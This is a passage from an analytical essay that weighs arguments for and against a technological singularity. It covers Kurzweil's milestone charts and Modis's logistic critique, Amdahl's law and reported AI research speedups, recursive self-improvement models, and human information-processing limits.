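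The difference here comes from the number of people in the world, which is outside the curve and didn't double. The parable of the lily pads in *The Six Epochs* works the same way. The pads double every few days. When they cover less than 1% of a lake, the owner feels safe enough to go on holiday, but seven doublings later they cover all of it. The pads reach that limit on a particular date because the lake has a fixed size.

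Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, argued against Kurzweil in *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011) that every exponential in a real growth process is the early part of a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling. On this view, a knee can lie no higher than about 13% of the way to the ceiling, where a pure exponential is already about 15% above the S-curve. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he concluded that only about one order of magnitude of growth remains after Kurzweil's knee. But Kurzweil defined the knee as the point where people start to notice the trend, and we can't infer the distance to the ceiling from that point. Modis's conclusion would follow if the knee were instead the point where growth starts to fall short of an exponential.

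An unmodified observer's brain has a fixed capacity. Rescaling the graph's vertical axis moves the curve and that capacity together, so it doesn't change the date at which they cross. Kelly's argument therefore works for insiders, who keep pace with the curve, but fails for anyone whose capacity stays fixed. Kurzweil could reasonably say that this was his point all along, but he still has to show that the crossing will look like a rupture.

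### The milestone charts

Kurzweil's evidence for long-run acceleration is a chart of milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie roughly on a straight line.

If that line has a slope of one, each wait is a fixed share of the time left before the present. If the share is a half, the waits keep halving, as in the speed explosion, and produce a finite-time singularity at the date labelled "the present". Whoever draws the chart chooses that date. Kelly noticed this, though he confused the chart with one where only the vertical axis is logarithmic, on which an exponential gives a straight line. He reproduced a version that the blogger Kevin Drum had extended to the present day, on which the singularity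 appeared to be happening already, and added that a chart drawn in 1800 would have put it in 1800.

We can check that last claim with *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026), which dates fourteen milestones from the domestication of fire to AI. The table gives the gap after each of the later milestones, and that gap as a share of the time left until 2000 and until 1800.

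| Milestone | Years to the next one | Share of time left until 2000 | Share of time left until 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cities, agriculture | 4,620 | 46% | 47% |
| Wheel, writing | 2,914 | 53% | 56% |
| Classical thought | 1,121 | 44% | 48% |
| Zero, decimals | 928 | 66% | 76% |
| Renaissance, printing press | 287 | 59% | 100% |
| Industrial revolution | 103 | 52% | – |
| Modern physics | 46 | 47% | – |
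| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 46 | 90% | – |
| Internet | 28 | – | – |

The shares in both columns stay between about a half and three quarters until the last entry, where the next milestone falls at or near the end of the chart. So Kelly was right that the chart would have looked much the same in 1800. The most recent gaps also fit his prediction. If each gap were half the time left before a singular date, the gap after modern physics would put that date in 1995, the gap after the transistor in 2041, and the gap after the Internet in 2051.

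Kurzweil called Drum's extension "utterly invalid", because nobody can extend a straight line along a logarithmic time axis. He wrote that the charts were meant only to show that change had accelerated. That is fair, but it means that the milestones don't support a date for the singularity in this century.

They may not be good evidence of acceleration either, if Kurzweil picked events that fit. He anticipated this objection and combined fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The trend still appeared, with more scatter. He also showed a version in which Modis had grouped the events into 28 clusters, which Kurzweil believes removes the noise.

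The lists are less independent than they look, since two of the fifteen are Modis's own. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) made the clusters from 302 dates in thirteen lists. Of the twelve lists by other people, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century, and its dates were too coarse, so Modis added his own list, partly to fill the gap. He also sorted the dates into time buckets that widen logarithmically into the past, chosen so that each would contain one cluster. Such buckets tend to produce evenly spaced points on a logarithmic chart. The raw dates do crowd towards the present, so Modis didn't create the trend, but his method probably makes it look more regular than it is. The twentieth-century clusters, which matter most to a forecast about the twenty-first, depend largely on his judgement.

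### Forgetting as an explanation

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber found an even neater pattern and then argued against it. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), he counted back from 2040 in human lifetimes of eighty years. Modern humans began to spread from Africa 512 lifetimes before 2040, bows and arrows appeared 256 lifetimes before, agriculture 128 and writing 64. The intervals keep halving until they reach half a lifetime, for the personal computer and the World Wide Web. He allowed each date an error of about 10%.

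Schmidhuber then disclosed that he was born in 1963, probably wouldn't live long past 2040, and would very much like to see history converge. He suspected a similar bias in Kurzweil's sources, who were all contemporary. He suggested that a historian in 1525 might have noticed that Western printing began around 1444, that Europeans reached America 48 years later, and that the Reformation followed 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, they would converge on 1540.

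He suggested that people may give equal space in memory to each doubling of distance into the past. Events from two to four lifetimes ago would get as much space as those from four to eight. If notable events had always occurred at a constant rate, and a list of milestones kept three from each of these intervals, the gaps between the listed events would double from each interval to the next one back. A logarithmic chart of them would show a straight line. Forgetting alone could therefore produce the line that Kurzweil attributes to acceleration.

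Combining fifteen lists averages out the quirks of individual compilers, but it doesn't remove a bias they share, and people who write at about the same time are likely to share this one. A good test would be to compare lists that historians actually wrote in different centuries. If the bias is real, each list should have a cluster of events near its own date that later lists leave out. Schmidhuber's historian of 1525 is invented, so the example shows how the bias could work but doesn't establish that it does.

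Forgetting can't fully explain the apparent acceleration over longer periods, because cities, writing and machinery did all come late in human history. The objection is much stronger for the last few centuries, where someone listing major inventions can choose among thousands and a few different choices would change the curve.

### Modis's slowdown

Modis used the milestones that Kurzweil borrowed and reached almost the opposite conclusion to Kurzweil's. He assumed they were all equally important, and defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The complexity added is then a constant divided by that time, so this measure contains no information beyond the dates.

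When Modis plotted complexity against the milestones' sequence numbers, a logistic curve fitted somewhat better than an exponential (with a confidence level of 70% against 30%). On the logistic curve, growth was fastest around 1990 and would slow from then on. The exponential implied that within 25 years equally important milestones would arrive five days apart, which Modis thought absurd. In an update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* two decades later, he noted that he had seen none of the milestones the exponential had predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018. If the predicted intervals had kept shrinking, they would have reached zero around 2020.

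In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis also criticised Kurzweil's methods. He called *The Singularity Is Near* one of the most serious books on the subject but said it lacked scientific rigour. He complained that singularity writers tend to neglect precise definitions and estimates of uncertainty.

Modis's own logistic forecast has done only a little better than the exponential one. It put the next milestone around 2033. In his 2026 paper he counts AI as a milestone and dates it to 2023, ten years earlier than the logistic forecast and fifteen years later than the exponential one. He expects the next cluster of inventions around 2050, adding less complexity than AI. He has also moved the peak of complexity from around 1990, in his 2002 paper, to the early twenty-first century. The two papers use different lists, so the comparison is rough, but his peak seems to move with the observer, much as Kelly's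 phantom does. All thirteen points in the 2026 fit lie before the fitted peak, so the decline is also an extrapolation.

### Getting used to change

The philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann denied there has been any acceleration to explain. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), he wrote that he had seen less technological progress than his parents had, let alone his grandparents. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, computers, most vaccines and all antibiotics. Child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80% in those years. Nordmann, who was born in 1956, could point mainly to information technology and the birth-control pill.

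Kurzweil's rule gives a very different answer. If we assume that the grandmother lived from 1885 to 1965 and that the rate of progress doubled every decade, then by 2008 Nordmann had lived through about nineteen times as much progress as she did in her whole life.

Kurzweil doesn't seem to have answered Nordmann directly. His general reply to sceptics is that people hold an "intuitive linear" view, in which they assume that change will continue at its recent pace because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight. Experiments support part of this. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend exponential series and found that their estimates fell far short. But this explains poor forecasts, not Nordmann's comparison, which was between two past periods.

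One of Nordmann's readers offered a better reply. He had shared Nordmann's impression, but abandoned it as his list of changes since about 1957 grew to include pacemakers, satellites, credit cards, container shipping and dozens of other things. He thought people forget improvements because there have been so many. This explanation has some merit, since Nordmann knew the inventions of his grandmother's lifetime as history and those of his own as everyday objects. But a longer list doesn't show which inventions mattered more, and Nordmann had based his argument on lives saved as well as on gadgets.

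The disagreement is a problem for Kurzweil whether or not his rule is right. If it is right, an educated, unenhanced man lived through a nineteenfold increase and thought progress had slowed, so steep acceleration need not look like a rupture to the people experiencing it. If the rule is wrong, the curve that was supposed to produce the rupture is in doubt. However, one man's impression is weak evidence, and the changes Kurzweil expects are much larger.

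Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expects people to keep adapting. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he wrote that the takeoff had started and was so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He described technological progress as one smooth curve that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". He asked readers to compare how AI's progress since 2020 would have sounded in 2020 with what those years were actually like.

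Any exponential curve looks steep ahead and flat behind from every point on it. This explains away one kind of apparent break, because if the future looks vertical from every date, its steepness is not evidence that something unusual is about to happen.

Altman's further claim, that living through the change will feel "impressive but manageable", doesn't follow from the curve. The past looks flat because the graph measures it in today's units. People who saw technology grow eightfold in thirty years still saw an eightfold change, even if the starting point looks low now. Altman bases his claim about the feeling on people getting used to new things. People who were amazed that AI could write a beautiful paragraph soon wonder when it will write a beautiful novel, and "wonders become routine". He cites no research for this, and he has an interest in a calm public. Faster, Please's *Sam Altman's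 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* describes him as hardly a disinterested observer.

Direct studies of how people get used to accelerating technology are hard to find. In a related study, *The End of History Illusion* (2013), the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 people about their personalities, values and preferences. People of all ages said they had changed a good deal over the past decade but expected to change little in the next. This is the reverse of Altman's picture, in which change looks steep ahead and flat behind. But the respondents were judging themselves, and people may judge technology differently.

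Kelly thought that habituation could hide even a real break. He expected a shift to a new level of organization, comparable to the invention of language, that nobody would perceive until it was over. He imagined a caveman trying without success to tell his friends round the fire that they have started talking. Kurzweil, by contrast, predicts a continuous process that will look like a rupture. People's reports at the time could therefore mislead in either direction.

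How well people can get used to technological change depends on its growth rate. Suppose, for illustration, that people need five years to get used to a new technology. If the total stock of technology doubles every decade, 29% of it is always less than five years old, so people would find the world no stranger in the hundredth decade than in the first. But Altman also suggests that AI might fit a decade's worth of research into a year. If all technology sped up that much, the stock would double every year, and 97% of it would be less than five years old. By this measure, exponential growth can continue indefinitely without making the world stranger to unmodified humans, unless the growth rate rises.

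## Whether technology can change as fast as circuits compute

Altman's decade of research in a year would be a tenfold rise in pace. Kurzweil expects a far larger rise, because he thinks machines will invent at the speed of their circuits. In *The Six Epochs*, he put the speed of signals in machines close to that of light, about 300 million metres a second, which is three million times the speed of about 100 metres a second he gave for the electrochemical signals in mammalian brains.

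Many nerve fibres are much slower than that, and signals in a chip's narrow wires travel well below the speed of light, so the exact ratio depends on which parts we compare. The gap in switching speed is similar, since a neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second while a processor completes a few billion cycles. Premise (1), that circuits work vastly faster than neurons, therefore holds.

Kurzweil imagines 1,000 scientists who each think 1,000 times faster than a person. Together they would do a million scientist-years of thinking in one calendar year. If they thought a million times faster than a person, he expects they would make a century of progress in an hour. For that to happen, fast circuits would have to produce fast thought, and fast thought would have to produce new technology, but much of the speed is lost at each step.

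### From switching to thinking

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter reports estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. By the higher estimate, a processor that runs at three billion cycles a second and performs one operation per cycle would need about 39 days to do what the brain does in one second. So a machine can think millions of times more slowly than a person even if its parts are millions of times faster than neurons. As Kurzweil himself pointed out, the brain makes up for its slow parts with about a hundred trillion connections that work at the same time.

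Computers also catch up by doing many operations at once. How fast an artificial mind thinks therefore depends on how much hardware it has and how many of its steps must wait for earlier ones. Three million to one is closer to an upper limit on its speed advantage than to an estimate of it. A copied brain might approach that limit if engineers could give every connection its own circuit, which nobody can do.

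Language models have to write their text in order. For each token (a word or part of a word), a model runs through all its layers and reads billions of stored numbers from memory. Reading from memory usually limits its speed more than transistor switching does. Commercial models of the mid-2020s typically wrote 50 to 200 tokens a second. At 100 tokens a second and three-quarters of a word per token, a model writes 4,500 words a minute. People speak at about 150 words a minute and read at about 240, so the model writes about 30 times as fast as people speak and 19 times as fast as they read. Specialised chips have run some models at over 1,000 tokens a second, which is about 300 times the speed of speech.

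In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, assumed that powerful AI would take in information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed, which roughly fits these speeds. Even 300 times human speed is only one ten-thousandth of Kurzweil's ratio.

Words per minute are also a poor measure of thought, since a model may write pages of reasoning to reach a conclusion that an expert sees at once. Comparing whole tasks is better, though most figures come from the companies that sell the models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes an upgrade that crashed tens of thousands of the company's training jobs. Its model Claude found the cause in about two hours, and Anthropic estimated the work would normally have taken two to three days. With eight-hour days, that is 8 to 12 times faster, though Anthropic chose which case to publicise.

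Anthropic also set a team of Claude agents an open research problem, how a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had recovered 23% of the performance lost to weak supervision in about a week. The agents recovered 97%, but they took 800 hours of combined running time to do it. If the two researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents spent ten times as many hours on the problem. Their advantage came at least partly from running in parallel. (The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring.)

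### Amdahl's law

The second conversion, from thought to technology, runs into a rule about computers that the engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967. Suppose that nothing can speed up a share f of a job, and that the rest runs s times faster. The whole job then runs faster by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

Suppose a tenth of the time in a ten-year research project goes to physical work that nobody can speed up. If the thinking becomes a million times faster, the other nine years shrink to less than five minutes, but the physical work still takes a year, so the project finishes only ten times faster. If physical work takes up a hundredth of the time, the project finishes a hundred times faster.

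| Share of time that nothing speeds up | Rest is 10 times faster | Rest is 1,000 times faster | Rest is 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| One tenth | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| One hundredth | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| One thousandth | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

Most results in the table are nearly the same whether machines think a thousand or a million times faster than people. Reaching even half of Kurzweil's millionfold gain would require the physical steps to take up no more than a millionth of the time, or 32 seconds in a year. A century of progress could fit into an hour only if all of that century's experiments, deliveries and building projects did as well.

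The law limits how soon one project finishes, but not how many projects can run at once. Suppose that machines designed ten thousand drugs in an afternoon and that all the trials could run side by side. Patients would wait years for the first drug, and then thousands would arrive together. The fixed wait would delay the burst of change without making it smaller, and patients might find it more abrupt than steady progress. Slow steps do limit the overall rate when each experiment depends on the result of the last, or when experiments compete for the same laboratories and volunteers.

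### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei makes a similar argument about science as a whole. He rejects "the Singularity", which he understands as the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days. He proposes looking instead at the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a task gains from extra intelligence and how soon.

He lists five things that can hold intelligence back. One is the speed of the outside world. Cell cultures can take days or weeks, animal experiments months, and human trials years or decades. Another is missing data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories, but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could forecast them only slightly further ahead than we can. Laws, habits and governments also cause delays, and the laws of physics set absolute limits.

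Even with these limits, Amodei thinks AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, which he calls a compressed century. He argues that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

He expects so large a gain because ingenuity seems to have been scarce. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, and often the same people make several. Biologists knew about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing tool. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so machines could pursue them in parallel. This is informed guesswork by a former biologist who now runs an AI company, and he presents it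 as guesswork.

Amodei imagines millions of copies of his AI, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Just one million would do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people. He expects them to speed up progress roughly tenfold, which is the limit under Amdahl's law when a tenth of the original time can't be shortened. This is radical by ordinary standards, but it implies that most of the extra thinking would produce very little extra progress.

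### Redesigning the slow steps

Amdahl's law assumes that the slow share of the work is fixed, but fast minds would have good reason to shrink it. Amodei agrees, and expects intelligence to be heavily bottlenecked at first but later to find ways around many of the bottlenecks. For instance, experiments on cells might replace experiments on animals, or better science might make human trials shorter and cheaper.

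Some economists think this could be enough for an explosion. The column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, in World Commerce Review, points out that AI workers could help design more efficient computer hardware, and that the extra output could pay for more computing power. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulated an economy with such loops. Fully automating software research, with only 5% automation in other sectors, produced a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this result as long as automation advanced fast enough.

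Most of the dispute is about that proviso, and a simulation cannot show that the real world meets it. Redesigning a slow step also takes time, because the first redesign has to use the slow methods that already exist. For example, researchers can show that a one-month drug trial predicts the result of a ten-year trial only after someone has run the ten-year trial. If each redesign then took half as long as the one before, the total wait would be finite, like the total time for the doublings in Chalmers's speed explosion, and bottlenecks would only cause a delay. But redesign times cannot keep halving indefinitely. Researchers cannot confirm in a week that a treatment given at fifty prevents dementia at eighty. A blood test might predict the outcome earlier, but confirming that the test works would also take decades.

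Manufacturing raises the same problem. Hutter notes that even if sped-up minds design the faster computers, real machines will have to build them. The economists Trammell and Korinek consider automating production more important than automating research. They found that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would dramatically raise economic growth, while automating research might not do so by itself.

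Suppose an automated factory could build a copy of itself in a year. The number of factories would double annually and grow a millionfold in twenty years. The world economy takes more than twenty years to double once, so this would be a change of growth regime, but it would still happen at the speed of construction. Redesign can make progress far faster than Amdahl's law suggests for a fixed process, but premise (2) requires change to keep pace with the circuits, and the changes described in this reply would be far slower.

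### What AI has done for Anthropic's research

AI research should be the easiest case for premise (2), since so much of it is software. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, all self-reported.

Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

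The figure of 52 measures how much faster the code ran, not how much faster Claude worked than a person. Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training, because the result depends on how inefficient the original code was. The comparison with a skilled human is more informative, and it shows that Claude is now far better at one well-defined part of research.

The gains shrink as the measure gets closer to research progress. Engineers at Anthropic merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview raised their output about fourfold, and Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. The length of task that leading AI models can complete used to double every seven months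 and now doubles every four. By that rough measure, progress across the industry has sped up by a factor of 1.75. Part of this speedup must come from the companies' growing staff and computing power, so AI's contribution is smaller still.

Anthropic explains some of this gap with Amdahl's law. Claude writes code faster than people can review it, so human review has become a bottleneck. The company has begun to redesign that step too, and an automated reviewer now reads proposed changes before they go in. Anthropic checked it against past failures of its public website and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible, which still leaves plenty for human reviewers to do.

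Another slow step is deciding what to try next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models to propose a better next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session ended, judged Mythos Preview's proposals better 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of five months earlier. But on another 127 occasions, when the researcher had chosen well, it judged the models' proposals better only about 20% of the time.

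### Writing code and shipping it

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a larger study from outside the AI companies, found the same pattern of shrinking gains. It followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and covered three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. It compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

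| Measure | Increase with all three generations of tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (proposals to merge changes) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits, the study's main measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The researchers also found that the overall number of new apps in four large software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps had not. The extra apps may be poor, or users may take time to find them, and the data cannot separate these explanations.

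Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human work later in the process, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25, where zero would mean no substitution at all. Amdahl's law corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5, so their estimate implies a tighter limit on the gains from AI. If human effort had half the weight at some stage of production, unlimited AI would double output at that stage under Amdahl's law, but would raise it by only 26% with an elasticity of 0.25.

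The study isn't a randomised experiment and hasn't been peer-reviewed. Developers who adopt new tools may differ from those who don't, although the researchers matched them on earlier activity and found no sign that the two groups were diverging beforehand. The study also leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use. Some releases may still be on the way, since the most capable agents are recent. Even so, a seventeenfold rise in the amount of code brought a rise of less than a third in finished software, in an industry that doesn't have to wait for factories or clinical trials.

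### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

A later explosion is still possible. If better AI speeds up AI research enough, each improvement could bring the next one sooner, and today's modest gains would be of little use in predicting the pace a few years from now. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how close the industry is to that point. It defines acceleration as self-sustaining if AI progress keeps getting faster even when the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same.

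In their model, this happens when the product of three quantities is greater than one. The first is the return to research effort, which they set at 1 because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. The second is the extra research effort that comes from a one-point gain on an index that combines many tests of AI capability. The third is the gain on that index from better algorithms, which they put at 6.5. The second must therefore be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive.

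To test whether the loop is strong enough, Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, a figure they regard as very likely too high. Claude had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, so the loop falls short even with that figure. They add, however, that the effect of each point is probably growing.

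This conclusion depends heavily on uncertain estimates. The same paper lists estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold a year, for training at small scale, to tenfold. If we use the tenfold figure and change nothing else, the return to research roughly doubles and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the loop would already sustain itself. But if Anthropic's staff are twice as productive rather than four times, the gain per point is about 4%, and the loop falls short even with the tenfold figure. In a note for METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems, two of the paper's authors called their calibration "very loose". They did not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

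Computing power is the most obvious physical limit on such a loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10% to the final training of its models. Researchers who thought a thousand times faster would still have to wait for those experiments to run. A loop can also speed up for a while and then stall. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfect programming could at most double its speed.

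### Where change could be nearly instantaneous

Change comes closest to machine speed where computers can both produce a result and check it. They can test a program or verify a formal proof without waiting for anything outside the computer, and a new version of a program can reach millions of devices within hours. They can also check much engineering design, as long as simulations are accurate enough to replace prototypes. Cunningham and colleagues expect the earliest acceleration in areas such as programming, mathematics and games, where checking is easy. In these fields premise (2) is plausible, at least for short bursts between experiments.

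Even changes to software tend to slow down when they depend on people. Anthropic reports that in the first weeks of a security project, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious weaknesses in important computer systems. The hard part then became repairing them quickly enough. Somebody has to write each repair, check that it doesn't break anything else, and persuade the system's owners to install it.

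Machines could speed up factories and clinical trials, but physical limits would keep both far slower than circuits. Adoption may be slower still. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Public resistance can also limit the computing power that the loop depends on. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Anthropic points out that politics has limits too, since more intelligence would not allow an election to be held sooner than the constitution permits.

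But slow adoption protects people only from changes that need their agreement. A program can break into computers without its victims' agreement, so an unmodified observer is more likely to experience machine-speed change in a network attack than in a new medicine. Most inventions would accumulate as finished designs until somebody built, tested or approved them.

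## How much change an unmodified human can follow

Premise (3) is that unmodified humans can follow change only up to a limited pace. "Follow" here covers four abilities: noticing that something has happened, understanding it, responding while a response can still make a difference, and reconstructing the events later from records. Whether people followed a network attack depends on which ability is meant, because an attack can finish before its victims know it has started, and investigators can still work out afterwards what happened.

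People can notice and respond to a change centuries before they understand it. Europeans noticed the plague of 1348 at once and responded as best they could, but nobody identified the bacterium behind it until 1894. A driver who brakes for a deer responds before she has had time to think.

### Ten bits a second

People need about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and longer when they have to interpret what they see. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) cites research finding that a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate. It adds that in many activities a person needs about a second to notice a cue and act on it.

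Reaction time matters in market crashes and network attacks. For slower changes, such as the arrival of a new medicine, the more relevant limit is how much a person can take in over a day or a year. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

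They count the different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task. A good typist copies 120 words a minute, which is two words or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries about one bit, so the typist processes about 10 bits a second. Meister told The Transmitter that this amounts to choosing among roughly 1,000 possible strings of letters each second (2¹⁰ is 1,024).

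Typing might be slow only because fingers are slow, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate perception from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. One record holder took in the cube's arrangement, about 65 bits, in 5.5 seconds, or roughly 12 bits a second. One memory champion memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or about 5 bits a second, and another memorised a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds, or about 18 bits a second. The light-sensitive cells of one eye can send more than a billion bits a second, so the brain discards nearly everything it receives.

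Ten bits a second is a round number in the middle of a wide range of estimates. Zheng and Meister's table gives 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects, and *Vision* (2025) estimates that people can recognise about 40 bits of visual information a second. But a factor of four is small compared with the speed ratios Kurzweil has in mind.

Critics have mostly questioned what the estimate leaves out. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculated that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second, if each of 14 joint groups can take ten positions and changes ten times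 a second. That figure is too high, because a joint's position depends heavily on where it was a tenth of a second earlier. In any case, the information used to control posture doesn't help people follow the news.

A limit of 10 bits a second doesn't directly limit how much change a person can follow, because bits measure how unpredictable a message is, not how important it is. One bit can tell a doctor whether a vaccine works. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) points out that a short sentence can convey a great deal because the speaker and listener already share a language, a history and their surroundings. By the same reasoning, someone who has lost that background needs far more bits to understand the same news. People might therefore fall behind even if reports arrived at a readable pace, because understanding each report would require knowing about developments they had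 missed.

An unmodified human cannot read fast enough to keep up with everything that is written. At 240 words a minute for eight hours a day, a person reads about 42 million words in a year. A language model that writes 4,500 words a minute produces that many in six and a half days.

Zheng and Meister expect that engineers will one day redesign roads for machines that process thousands of bits a second, and that humans will have to keep off them because they are too slow. Parts of the stock market may already move too fast for humans to take part.

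### Price movements too fast for traders

*Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013) argues that fast trading produces a new kind of market behaviour. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched US share prices for crashes and spikes in which the price ticked in one direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 between January 2006 and February 2011, about 14 per trading day. Two of their examples lasted 25 milliseconds, a tenth of the time a person needs to press a button.

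The sizes of moves that lasted more than a second followed a power law, as price changes over longer periods do. The pattern broke down when the researchers included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950. They concluded that people lose their influence on prices at these speeds and that the market enters an "all-machine phase". They suggested that the crash threshold is lower because most traders own shares and so react to a fall as fast as they physically can.

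In one model, the sudden price moves come from crowding. N traders watch the last m price movements, and 2^(m+1) strategies are possible. Very fast programs have to be simple, so m is small and the traders outnumber the strategies. Many of them then buy or sell together by coincidence, and price fluctuations grow in proportion to N. At slower speeds, people and more complicated programs use more varied strategies, and the fluctuations grow only with the square root of N.

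The price records don't show who was trading, so Johnson and colleagues inferred from the timing alone that no humans were involved. They accepted that other explanations might fit, and later work supports one. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun et al., 2018) attributes at least 60% of the events studied mainly to large orders, and concludes that high-frequency trading was not the primary cause of most of them. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) finds that liquidity, meaning how easily traders can buy or sell without moving the price, plays a dominant role. A large order in a thin market uses up the nearby offers and makes the price jump, whether a person or a program placed it. A human can therefore cause an event too fast for any human to follow, so "all-machine" probably overstates what the data show.

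Whatever caused these moves, nobody could notice or respond to them as they happened, but researchers could reconstruct them years later because the exchanges had kept precise records. People can also prepare a response in advance. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Regulators took nearly five months to produce their account of the crash. They also responded to it with rules that automatically paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved too far, which gave people time to think.

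Most investors never knew about the ultrafast market moves, and very few people experienced them as a break. Change too fast to notice will not look like a break unless its consequences last long enough for people to see them.

### Watching the recording later

Hutter considered whether outsiders could follow a society of minds running on computers if they recorded it. He wrote that for a while they might analyse the records "in slow motion with an increasing lag".

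Suppose the society runs k times faster than ours and a viewer watches a complete recording of it, slowed to normal speed. Each calendar year adds k years of events to the recording, but the viewer watches only one of them, so the backlog grows by k − 1 years every year. If k is 10, after a decade the viewer has watched ten years of events and has 90 left. If k is a million, a full year of viewing covers only the first 32 seconds of calendar time.

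To stay up to date, the viewer needs a summary that keeps only one part in k. If k is constant, the same degree of compression works indefinitely. Summaries have to become increasingly compressed only if k keeps rising, as it would in a speed explosion.

People already rely on heavy compression to follow the world. About 8.3 billion people together live through 8.3 billion years of experience each year, and each of us learns about the rest from drastic summaries. These work partly because many lives are alike, so a summary can leave out what repeats. A society that constantly invents things may repeat itself less, which would make it harder to summarize. Hutter considers the extreme case of a society that compresses its own information as far as possible. Perfectly compressed data look like random noise to an outsider.

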